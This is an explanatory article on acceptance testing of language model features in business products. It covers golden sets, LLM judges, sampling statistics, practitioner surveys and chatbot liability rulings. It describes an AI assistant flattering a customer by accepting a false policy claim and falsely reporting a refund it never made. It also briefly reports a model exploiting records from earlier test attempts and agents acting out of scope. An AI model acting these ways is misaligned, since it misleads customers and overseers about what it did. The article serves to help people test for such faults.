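# How businesses acceptance-test language model features, and what the tests miss

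## What is tested when a business adds a language model to a product

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the large ones and sell access to them over the internet. Other businesses build features on these models. For example, a bank might use one to answer questions in the chat window on its help page, or a law firm might use one to search old contracts. The company that trains the model is the *model maker*, and the business that builds a feature on it and offers it to users is the *deployer*.

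Before release, the deployer has to decide whether the feature is good enough, and the checks it runs to do so are its *acceptance test*. Acceptance testing is long established and fairly settled for ordinary software, but for language model features it is new and not yet settled, and the first difficulty is working out what is being tested.

### The parts of a feature

For example, an online shop might add a refund assistant to its website that handles 50,000 chat conversations a month. The shop gives customers thirty days from delivery to return an item. The assistant is allowed to explain this policy, look up orders, and refund qualifying orders worth up to $100. It must hand anything else to a member of staff.

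Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model receives her message after the *system prompt*, the shop's standing instructions, which set the assistant's tone and limit what it may do. A search step, called *retrieval*, adds the passages from the shop's policy pages that best match her question. The model can also call *tools*, which are pieces of the shop's own software, such as one that returns the order record and another that pays the refund. Once the results come back, the model writes a reply. A filter checks the reply for things it must not contain, such as card numbers, and the interface displays it with any links, buttons and warnings the designers have added.

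Any of these parts can fail while the model works. The search may fetch last year's policy. The refund tool may time out and return nothing, and the model may write a confirmation anyway. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) warn in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that errors can compound with each step in a multi-step system. If a conversation takes five steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole conversation succeeds only about 90% of the time.

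So the shop can learn rather little about its assistant from the model's published test scores. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed nineteen people who build products on language models and distinguished two kinds of evaluation. Model-level evaluation measures what a model can do, mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Product-level evaluation covers the complete system, including the interface and how people work with it, in the setting where they use it. One interviewee, a software engineer in process automation, described benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for product-level evaluation.

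In the interview study, teams that tested the complete system could not act on their results because they could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model had caused a failure. This problem gave the study its title. Rudd and colleagues recommend testing individual components separately as well as testing the whole, much as programmers test single functions. The shop could keep one set of cases that checks only whether the search fetches the right policy page, and another that checks only whether the model requests the right refund. These sets would help its engineers find a fault, but they would not show that the whole assistant works, because improving one component can make another part of the system worse. Van der Maden and colleagues note that earlier research on machine-learning engineering had described this problem.

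### Three faults in the refund assistant

The assistant could go wrong in any number of ways. Three of them call for quite different tests.

A customer writes that the shop allows sixty days for returns and asks to send back a coat she received forty-five days ago. The assistant agrees and tells her to post it, although the limit is thirty days. If she had asked how long she had, the same assistant would have answered correctly. This is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice.

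Another customer reads that his $60 refund is on its way, but the shop's payment records show none, either because the tool failed or because the model never called it. *Deception* is output that misleads people about the facts, or about what the system did or is doing, regardless of what, if anything, the model intended.

Some months after release, the shop starts selling mattresses with a hundred-night trial. The test cases do not cover mattresses because the shop did not sell them when its staff wrote the tests. A customer asks to return her mattress on night forty, and the assistant refuses, citing the thirty-day rule. This is a case of *distribution drift*, in which the questions customers ask come to differ from the questions tested.

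Any of these faults would matter even if it were rare. A fault in one conversation out of 500 would affect a hundred customers a month. The false refund confirmation is also hard to spot because it reads exactly like a true one, so testers can catch it only by checking the payment records.

### Why ordinary software tests transfer badly

A conventional refund form is easy to test. The tester enters an order thirty-one days old, expects a rejection, and gets the same rejection every time. After testing orders that are twenty-nine, thirty and thirty-one days old, she can be fairly confident that the form will also reject one that is ninety days old.

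A language model feature may give different answers to the same input. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software picks one, usually with some deliberate randomness. Rudd and colleagues also cite chains of model calls and inconsistencies in the data and outside services that feed the system. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Even three passes in a row are limited evidence, since an assistant that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will achieve them 73% of the time. Small changes in wording can also alter the answer, so a correct reply to "Can I return this after 31 days?" does not guarantee one to "got this last month, too late?"

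Testers must also decide what counts as correct. The refund form has one right output, but the assistant can explain the thirty-day rule in hundreds of acceptable ways, and no automatic method can establish in general that two answers mean the same thing. Older scoring methods count shared words instead. Rudd and colleagues illustrate the problem with ROUGE, a family of scores that measure the overlap between an answer and an approved reference. If the reference describes the Apollo 11 Moon landing, an answer that copies much of its wording but sends the astronauts to Mars would score higher than a correct paraphrase that has "moon rocks" where the reference has "lunar samples". They suggest comparing each answer with several differently worded references. This helps correct paraphrases score better, but a false answer that borrows the wording of any one reference can still score well. In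 a refund conversation, the only error may be "sixty" in place of "thirty". An engineer working on a healthcare speech system told van der Maden and colleagues that "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report".

The model can also change without the shop doing anything, because it runs on the model maker's computers. The maker may update it, or withdraw it and move the shop to a successor. Businesses can often stay on a particular version for a time, which postpones the change. Once the model has changed, the shop's old test results describe a system its customers no longer use.

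### Quality, measurement and threshold

A business has to make three decisions before it can test a requirement such as "the assistant should be helpful", and van der Maden and colleagues name each one. A *construct* is the quality to be judged, such as accuracy or usefulness. A *measurement* makes that quality observable, through an expert's opinion, a user rating or an automated score, and a measurement that yields a number is a *metric*. A *criterion* is the threshold for what counts as good enough. In their example, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score is the metric, and the criterion is that F1 must exceed 0.95.

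The F1 score combines two proportions. Say the shop wants to know whether its assistant hands the right conversations to staff. *Precision* is the share of handed-over conversations that really needed a person. *Recall* is the share of conversations needing a person that the assistant handed over. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.8, F1 is about 0.85, and the assistant misses the 0.95 threshold. Swapping the two figures leaves F1 unchanged, but the shop would probably care about the difference, because the assistant would then fail to hand over a tenth of the difficult customers instead of a fifth. One interviewee, a data scientist, chose F1 because it gave colleagues a single number they could follow. That is a reasonable motive, but F1 doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

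For the three faults, the shop might settle on something like this (the figures are invented).

| Quality | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the policy when a customer misstates it | Share of test conversations containing a false claim about the policy in which the assistant gives the correct rule | 98% |
| Reports its own actions truthfully | Share of announced refunds that appear in the payment records | 100% |
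| Answers correctly about new products | Share of answers about recently launched products that staff mark as correct | 95% |

A mistake in one column does not show up in the others. The shop may choose the right quality but measure it badly. Helpfulness could be measured by the share of tasks completed, a satisfaction score or an expert's rating, and each leaves something out. If the shop relied on satisfaction scores gathered straight after the chat, the customer with the forty-five-day-old coat would probably give full marks because the assistant had just promised her a refund, so its mistake would raise the score.

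Someone at the shop has to set the threshold by judging how much harm is acceptable, because statistics cannot determine that. If one customer in a hundred misstates the policy, that makes 500 conversations a month. An assistant that only just meets the 98% threshold will make about ten wrong promises in those conversations.

Businesses mainly use four routines to test a language model feature. A *golden set* is a fixed collection of test inputs with approved answers or grading criteria, which the business runs before release and again after changes. An *LLM judge* is a second language model that grades the answers, because people cannot read them all. A *red-team checklist* is a list of deliberate attempts to make the feature misbehave. *Monitoring* means checking real customer conversations for faults after release.

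### Who answers for what a chatbot says

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within ninety days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. It later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that it could not be liable for information from a chatbot.

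In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline in effect argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but the decision did not depend on whether it did.

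A German case is closer to the modern product. Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, had an AI chatbot on its website. In April 2025 somebody asked it whether the two doctors who manage the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes, and in reply to further questions it gave two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and has published the judgment that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot, that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that it drew only on the company's own web pages and FAQs. Nobody disputed that those texts made no false claim about the doctors' qualifications, so checking them would not have been enough to catch the chatbot's wrong answers.

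The court treated the answers as the company's own conduct. It relied on the changes Aesthetify had made to the chatbot after the complaint, which were an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist. The law firm HÄRTING explains in *A chatbot gone astray* that the ruling turned on the company's responsibility for the tool and its having enough influence over it. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rules it wanted applied, because patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications, a wrong answer was foreseeable, and the company could reasonably have made such an easy fix before launch. HÄRTING concludes that a deployer can hardly foresee every answer and should react quickly when one goes wrong. That is true of chatbots in general, but the question in this case was easy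 to predict, and a single entry in a golden set would have tested it.

The court issued an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), reads the two cases as a sign that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were. This fits Hamm better than Moffatt, because the Canadian tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care and found that Air Canada had not met it. Under that standard, a deployer with records of serious testing might still have a defence. DLA Piper knew of no comparable American ruling in June 2026. But under California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although it can still contest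 causation and foreseeability.

The refund assistant's mattress answer looks much like the Air Canada one, because it plainly misstates the shop's own terms. The coat answer is a less certain case, since the customer opens by asserting a sixty-day policy. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with a slanted question like this, because the questions put to Aesthetify's chatbot had been neutral.

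## What companies report doing before and after release

Businesses rarely publish how they test their language model features, so most of the evidence comes from asking the people who build them. Academic researchers have held long interviews and run small surveys. News sites and software vendors have run larger surveys with shorter questions, and some vendors' results make their own products seem necessary.

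Many of these studies cover only *agents*, features that use tools to work through a task in several steps. The refund assistant is a simple agent, because it looks up an order before it pays a refund. A help page that only answers questions is not an agent, and its builders may test it quite differently.

### People do most of the checking

Checking by hand was common before today's models existed. Zhou and colleagues questioned people who built text-generating software before the boom of 2022, in a study summarised by Van der Maden and colleagues. Most worked in universities, and 71% trusted manual inspection over automated methods. Nahar and colleagues (2024) later used 26 interviews and 332 survey responses to study Microsoft teams that were adding language models to the company's products. Those teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, 46.5% reported choosing their metrics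 ad hoc, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Microsoft has more money and expertise than nearly any other deployer, so testing at most other companies was probably no more advanced at the time.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figures on evaluation methods. Between July and October 2025, the team surveyed 306 people who build agents and kept the 86 responses about systems in live use or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods. Of those, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could pick several methods, and 39% combined a judge with human checks.

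Those percentages represent 23, 16 and 13 of the 31 respondents, so judges lead rules by only three people. Even if the sample had been random, the true share using human checks could be between about 57% and 86%. It was not random, because it leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues say they do not offer their findings as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

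"Human checking" also covers two different activities. An expert may read test answers before release, or an engineer may approve each action that a live agent proposes. The second protects users but doesn't show how well the agent would work alone. It suits the systems in the study, because about half of them served the company's own employees and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. It would work poorly for the refund assistant, which has 50,000 conversations a month. If staff spent two minutes reading each one, the shop would need about ten people doing this full time.

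In a survey by Dynatrace, respondents reported that humans verify 69% of the decisions that agents make. This figure isn't directly comparable with the findings of Pan and colleagues, who counted people who use a method rather than the share of decisions checked. According to APMdigest, Dynatrace's answers came from 919 senior leaders at companies with revenues of at least $100 million, in November and December 2025. Few people at that level are likely to have an actual count, so the 69% is probably an impression. Dynatrace sells observability software, which records what a running system does, and it concluded from the survey that observability is what makes human oversight effective.

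### Vibe checks and thumbs up

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed nineteen participants between February and May 2025. Twelve began with "vibe checks", which means trying the product informally and judging whether the answers feel right. Seventeen collected feedback from users, fifteen worked with subject experts, and thirteen attempted some kind of automated test. Only three actively used LLM judges. Another decided against them because he regarded a judge as a black box whose verdicts he could not trace.

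Three in nineteen is far below the 52% in Pan's survey. The interviews took place some months earlier, when practice was changing fast, and included designers, researchers and marketing staff as well as engineers. Survey respondents may also tick "LLM judge" on a list after one experiment, whereas interviewees have to bring it up and describe it. Neither number is a good estimate for businesses in general.

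Some vibe checks were fairly systematic. A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, read the answers aloud, and scored each one in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement used his first impressions to decide what to look for, then generated many more answers with different models and settings for users to rate.

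Researchers disagree about whether heavy reliance on manual work is a weakness. The two earlier studies treated it as a burden or a stage on the way to better metrics. Van der Maden and colleagues think it may be a necessary adaptation, because formal metrics miss qualities that people notice at once. Their argument is persuasive for tone or character, but much less so for rare faults. If the refund assistant falsely confirms a refund in one conversation out of 500, a tester who tries a hundred conversations has an 18% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

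User feedback brings in far more conversations, but six of the interviewees questioned the value of simple ratings such as a thumbs up or down. One, who worked on legal research, pointed out that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and a thumbs down doesn't show which. Another described people trying out a car's voice interface. When it did something only roughly related to the request, the technical staff called this a bug, but the user was delighted and would have rated it a success.

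### Few teams have a golden set

Pan and colleagues also interviewed the teams behind twenty agents as case studies. Fourteen of the agents were in full production and six were in pilots. Fifteen of the twenty teams had no benchmark set (the researchers' term for a golden set). They relied instead on A/B tests (comparisons of two versions on randomly divided users), user feedback and monitoring. All three produce results only once people are using the product, so for many of these teams the first systematic measurement probably came after release.

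The five teams that built a test set mostly started from material they already had, such as support tickets, logs and old test cases. One team wrote its set from scratch, and experts supplied the right answers.

The others had reasons for going without. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams described spending months collecting and labelling data. A company that customises its agent for every client would need a new set for each. For some work, it also takes a long time to find out whether the agent was right. A team whose agent prepared insurance approvals learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients. Programming is the exception, because teams can compile and test a coding agent's output immediately.

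None of this applies strongly to the refund assistant. The shop has one returns policy, a file of past customer messages, and payment records that show whether a refund was sent. A small online retailer may therefore find a golden set easier to write than a hospital would, and the 75% shouldn't be taken as a sign that writing one is impractical.

Companies focus less on deliberate attacks than on the product's ordinary quality. The teams in Pan and colleagues' case studies said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and for security they relied mainly on limiting what the agent could do, such as by giving it read-only access. In van der Maden's interviews, red-teaming came up as one of several things outside experts might be asked to do.

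### The results-actionability gap

Seventeen of the nineteen people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem called the *results-actionability gap*. One cause was feedback too general to act on. A Black woman who tried a training chatbot told its makers that it seemed patronising. They accepted this, but they could not tell from it whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

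In a more worrying case for acceptance testing, a researcher at a large software company measured groundedness, the extent to which the documents behind an answer support it, but her team had no criterion for judging the scores. She asked her colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5, and the most they promised was to "monitor for trends". When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

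Repairing a feature and holding back its release are separate problems, although the study gives them one name. Engineers can't repair a feature until they know which part failed, but they can hold back its release once they know it missed a threshold somebody had agreed to enforce. If the refund assistant announces refunds that never reach the payment records, the shop can postpone the launch before anyone has found out why.

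Enforcement is harder when problems surface late in development. A data scientist recalled that the response at that stage was "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." His remedy was to start with a list of things that must not happen, derive requirements from it, and tie every test to a requirement, so that a failed test meant a requirement had not been met. Another interviewee said that some teams launched without evaluating at all.

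### Features that pass and then fail

*The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of 157 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. Half said that in the past year their organisation had released an agent or language model feature that passed its internal evaluations and then caused a failure in front of customers. A quarter said this had happened more than once. As a publisher, VentureBeat benefits more from a striking headline than from sales of any particular tool.

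Later waves gave similar results. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reported a share of just under half in July. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported 61% for August, from a survey of 140 respondents. The August figure excludes organisations that do no testing before release, which made up 8% of the June sample. Excluding them from the June figure as well raises it from 50% to about 54%, and with samples this small the remaining difference could easily be chance.

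VentureBeat's figure of one half is the share of organisations that reported at least one failure in twelve months, not the chance that a tested feature will fail. A company that released ten features a year, each with a 7% chance of failing in front of a customer after passing its tests, would have a 52% chance of at least one such failure. Larger organisations in the June survey were slightly more likely to report a failure than smaller ones (54% against 48%), which fits this explanation, though only 57 respondents came from the larger organisations. The survey also defined failure broadly, from a single incorrect output to a broken workflow.

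Other answers changed too much from month to month to plausibly reflect changes in practice. The share of organisations that fully trusted automated evaluation was 5% in June and nearly tripled by July. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Plumb notes that separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members answered each time, which seems a more likely cause of the swings.

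The same caution applies to the survey's question about letting agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review. In June, 66% of respondents said their organisations already allowed this for low-risk agents or were building towards it. The August headline figure was 56%, but it covered only organisations that use autonomous agents. Among all August respondents, the share was 47%, so comparing only the headline figures gives the wrong size for the change. There may well have been a real change, since final decision-makers also became more cautious between July and August.

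Reported failure rates also depend on how hard a company looks for failures. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications platform, in which 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after release. The share was 81% among those with the most mature governance, probably because careful companies notice more faults and are readier to switch an agent off. If so, a high withdrawal rate is partly good news. In 16% of cases the company could not work out what had gone wrong, which is another example of the results-actionability gap, here in agents already serving customers.

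### What companies watch after release

VentureBeat asked in June what organisations monitor once an agent is live. In 51% of them, monitoring covered only whether requests completed, how long they took and what they cost. Another 23% ran automatic checks on whether the answers were right. The remaining respondents said their organisation reviewed answers occasionally, or didn't know what it monitored.

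The first group would see nothing wrong with a false refund confirmation, because the request completes quickly and the software reports no error. Many organisations that told VentureBeat they had seen no failures may therefore have been poorly placed to detect any, and the true share could be higher than half. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar problem among IT professionals, 56% of whom could not measure the quality of their agents' output.

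Companies also replace models after release. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) gives results from VentureBeat's October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of those who had done this, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who needed over a month. Only 13% found it nearly as easy as the one-line change that model-switching software is advertised to provide.

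Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had run into the same trouble. They had developed their prompts and evaluations around one model's behavior, and a newer model could break a working agent, so one team kept an old model running alongside its replacement. Companies that depend on vibe checks and user ratings have to start again with a new model, whereas those with a golden set can at least run it to see what has changed.

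### Sycophancy and deception

None of the figures above shows how many teams test for sycophancy or deception. The closest category in VentureBeat's question about budgets is "safety and policy evaluation", which Plumb describes as checking whether an agent refuses when it should, keeps to policy and avoids harmful output. In August, 11% of respondents expected this to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, down from 16% in July, while 30% chose human review. The question was about growth, so a company that already does this testing thoroughly might have picked something else.

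*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an incident survey by the research firm EMA, and its title gives the main result. An agent exceeding its instructions is serious, but it may do so openly, and the percentage doesn't show whether anyone had tested for this behavior.

The interviews offer some indirect evidence. A few of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used LLM judges to check whether answers were truthful, or whether the retrieved documents supported them. Checking answers against the documents could catch the assistant that accepts a customer's claim of a sixty-day return period, because the shop's policy page gives thirty days, but only if the test set included a customer who gets the policy wrong. Some teams tested only the "happy path", in which users behave as the designers expect. The check would not catch the false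 refund confirmation, because no policy page records whether a payment went out.

If teams were asked in a survey "Do you test for sycophancy?", too many would probably say yes, because they could count a check on tone. It would be harder for them to overstate their testing if they were asked whether any test case contains a user who confidently states something false, or whether anyone compares what the assistant says it has done with the company's records.

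## Building a golden set and setting the pass mark

The people who build a golden set decide much of what an acceptance test can find. The set will test how the feature handles a customer who confidently misquotes the returns policy, or a refund tool that times out, only if someone adds that case.

GitHub and Anthropic have both described this work in useful detail. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* follows a single feature. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, scans that code for passwords and keys published by accident. Many of the strings it flags only look like credentials, so the company wanted a language model to filter out the false alarms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is a more general guide, based on the model maker's own tests and its work with customers. One example is a support agent that may refund up to $100, much like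 the refund assistant.

### Choosing the cases

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, because early changes to a feature tend to have effects large enough to show in a small set. Teams often put off building a set because they think they need hundreds of cases. The refund assistant has no failures to draw on before release, but the shop's staff have answered similar customers by email for years and know which questions cause trouble.

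Complaints give a skewed picture, though, because user feedback leans towards bad experiences, as Rudd and colleagues warn. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes how the company, whose software runs online shops, gave up hand-picked golden sets for its merchant assistant and now samples real conversations. A random sample has the advantage that its share of failures estimates the share among all users.

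A random sample of conversations can miss rare failures. Suppose the refund tool times out in one conversation out of 100, and in a fifth of those the model confirms the refund anyway. That makes one false confirmation in 500 conversations. A random sample of 300 would contain about three timeouts and have a 45% chance of including a false confirmation. If the testers wrote 20 cases that forced the tool to time out, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 99%.

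The shop should probably test the assistant on both a random sample and a set of deliberately difficult cases, and report the results separately. If the assistant fails a fifth of the forced timeouts, that is a serious fault, but it doesn't mean a fifth of customers will receive a false promise.

The shop will have to invent some cases. GitHub supplemented its realistic cases with synthetic examples of unusual formats, missing context and other patterns that its data rarely contained. The shop could ask a language model to rewrite one complaint in twenty styles, from terse to furious. Rudd and colleagues call a machine-written collection a "silver" set, which people can gradually correct until it is good enough to count as golden.

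The set also needs pairs of cases that look alike but require different answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of a customer returning a damaged item and one who has simply changed her mind. If every case in the refund set were a claim the shop should reject, an assistant that refused everybody would get full marks. Similarly, when Anthropic tested whether its chatbot searched the web at the right times, it found that it needed both questions that required a search and questions that didn't.

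### Deciding what counts as correct

Old records can mislead when used as ready-made answers. GitHub found that some developers closed alerts because they had replaced the credential, while others had accepted the risk or just wanted to get on with other work, so a closed alert was not necessarily a false alarm. The company treated these labels as clues, and it recommends checking the important or ambiguous ones by hand. Similarly, a refund on day thirty-six in the shop's files may only mean that a member of staff was being kind to a regular customer.

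Someone who knows the policy therefore has to write an approved answer or a list of criteria for each case. Criteria usually work better for conversations because so many wordings are acceptable. The case of the forty-five-day-old coat would contain the customer's messages, a test order with the right delivery date, and three requirements. The reply must give the thirty-day limit, it must not invite her to send the coat back, and the payment records must be unchanged afterwards.

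That last requirement concerns the state of the company's systems after the conversation, which Anthropic calls the *outcome*, rather than what the agent wrote. In Anthropic's refund example, code checks whether the refund went through, and a language model grades whether the agent was sympathetic and explained the result clearly.

The criteria need testing too, because a broken test case can make a working model appear to fail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grading code rejected 96.12 when the correct answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic corrected several such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. For each case, the company recommends writing one response that passes every check, to prove that the case is solvable.

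A check can also be too lenient, and testing it on a correct response won't reveal that. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a hundred simulated office tasks. Each task's check had to pass a correct run and fail about seven deliberately wrong ones. The shop could easily do the same by pasting in a reply that promises the coat refund and seeing whether the case rejects it.

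Experts sometimes disagree about which answers are correct. Suppose a customer asks on day twenty-nine to return a lamp but can't post it until day thirty-two. One member of staff passes an answer that accepts the return and another fails it, because the policy page doesn't specify whether the request or the parcel must arrive within thirty days. Whoever is in charge of returns must decide which applies before clearer instructions for the labellers can help, and the policy page then needs correcting too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends having two people label each case separately before they resolve their differences, so that disagreements like this come to light.

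The usual measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the agreement that luck alone would produce. If p₁ is the share of cases on which two people agree and p₀ the share on which they would agree by chance,

κ = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

Suppose two members of staff each pass 80 answers out of 100 and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Shopify, which has at least three product experts label its conversations, also reports 0.69 for agreement between people. Commey treats anything above 0.6 as substantial agreement and anything below 0.4 as a sign that the grading instructions are ambiguous. But the two people here still disagree about one answer in ten, so a pass mark of 98% would mean little if only one of them graded the answers.

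### Keeping cases back and rerunning the set

Engineers study failed cases and adjust the system prompt to fix them. If they paste a failed case and its correct answer into the prompt, the assistant will pass that case next time by copying the answer.

A set can also become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody copies its cases. Suppose an engineer tries twenty versions of the prompt, all equally good, and each answers 95% of questions correctly. If their results are independent, there is about a 92% chance that at least one version will score 98 or more on a set of 100 cases. The engineer will keep that version and believe it is an improvement.

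Commey recommends holding back some cases and never using them to choose between versions. The shop might give its engineers one collection and ask somebody else to keep another 300 cases for the release decision. Neither set should be posted publicly online, because model makers train on web text and a model may already have seen the answers.

GitHub reran its tests after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the way it assembled the input or the surrounding software. For each run it recorded the versions of the prompt, model and dataset, and it changed one major thing at a time so it could tell what had caused any difference. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also calls for rerunning tests after major updates to the underlying documents. The shop would therefore have reason to rerun its set after adding a new returns page, even if no engineer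 had touched the assistant.

One of Commey's experiments shows why even a harmless-looking change needs a rerun. He added some generic rules to the prompts of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which had to answer questions from documents and cite them. The number of cases it passed fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Stricter format instructions had improved results on a different task, extracting data from text, so a team that tested only that task would have missed the fall. A fall of that size may be unusual, because the model was far weaker than those businesses can use now and the thirty cases were expanded from fifteen originals.

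### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant passes all 300 cases the shop held back. If the cases are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The shop can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At 50,000 conversations a month, that still allows up to about 500 failures.

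When a test has no failures, dividing three by the number of cases approximates the upper limit on the failure rate. Software that calculates two-sided intervals will give a slightly higher limit, about 1.2%, because it reserves half of the 5% for the lower limit.

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would affect fifty customers a month, but it has only about a 26% chance of appearing in the 300 cases. The shop would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

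Many testing tools don't make this uncertainty visible. The standard textbook margin of error for a pass rate m, measured on n cases, is

1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

When every case passes, m is 1 and the margin is zero, which would mean that the assistant never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method generally underestimates uncertainty on small sets, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for small pass-or-fail sets, and Arawjo's own software reports no statistics below fifteen cases. He found that promptfoo and Weave, two tools used in industry, gave no measure of uncertainty, so a score of 100% would look the same in them whether it came from 30 cases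 or 3,000.

The 1% figure also depends on the cases being independent and representative. If the 300 cases are thirty situations, each in ten wordings, and all the wordings of a situation pass or fail together, the shop has only thirty independent cases. The upper limit then rises to nearly 10%, or almost 5,000 conversations a month. If customers start asking about a product that the set doesn't cover, the figure won't apply to those questions, however many cases the set has. The calculation also assumes that the grader makes no mistakes.

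A rough estimate of quality needs fewer cases. Rudd and colleagues calculate that about 246 are enough to estimate a pass rate of around 80% to within five percentage points, although five points represent 2,500 of the shop's conversations a month. Detecting a change takes more cases. Commey suggests 400 to 600 per version to detect a five-point difference. This is about right for an improvement from 90% to 95%, but one from 80% to 85% would need roughly 900. Testing both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number.

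### Running each case more than once

A case that the assistant handles correctly 95% of the time will pass eight independent runs in a row only about 66% of the time, so the shop would reject it about a third of the time if it required eight out of eight. Yet eight straight passes are weak evidence about a single case, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models twenty times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all twenty attempts. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, it would have completed almost none twenty times in a row, so the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks, while the model handled many others dependably. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports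 the same pattern, with scores on the median task hardly varying between repeats. Repeated runs can therefore show the shop's engineers which cases are unstable.

They also prevent teams from reporting a lucky attempt. The best agent that Barres and colleagues tested solved 84% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50% all three times. The right figure depends on the product. A programmer can generate three solutions and keep the one that works. A customer has only one conversation about her refund, so the share of single runs that succeed is the shop's best guide to how many customers will get a wrong answer. If 200 people a month ask the same question and the assistant answers it correctly 95% of the time, about ten will get a wrong answer.

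Running 300 cases eight times produces 2,400 conversations but still tests only 300 cases. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repeated runs will measure accuracy on the fixed set almost exactly, but they make the estimate for the wider population only somewhat more precise, because they add no new cases.

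Each run must also start from a clean state. If the first run refunds the test order and nobody resets the database, the second run will start with an already refunded order. Anthropic found that in some of its internal tests, Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading records left by earlier attempts.

### A separate threshold for severe errors

Suppose the shop requires an overall pass rate of 95% and gets these results (the figures are invented).

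| Type of case | Cases | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the returns policy | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| Order lookups and ordinary refunds | 120 | 119 | 99% |
| Refunds where the tool times out | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All cases | 300 | 293 | 98% |

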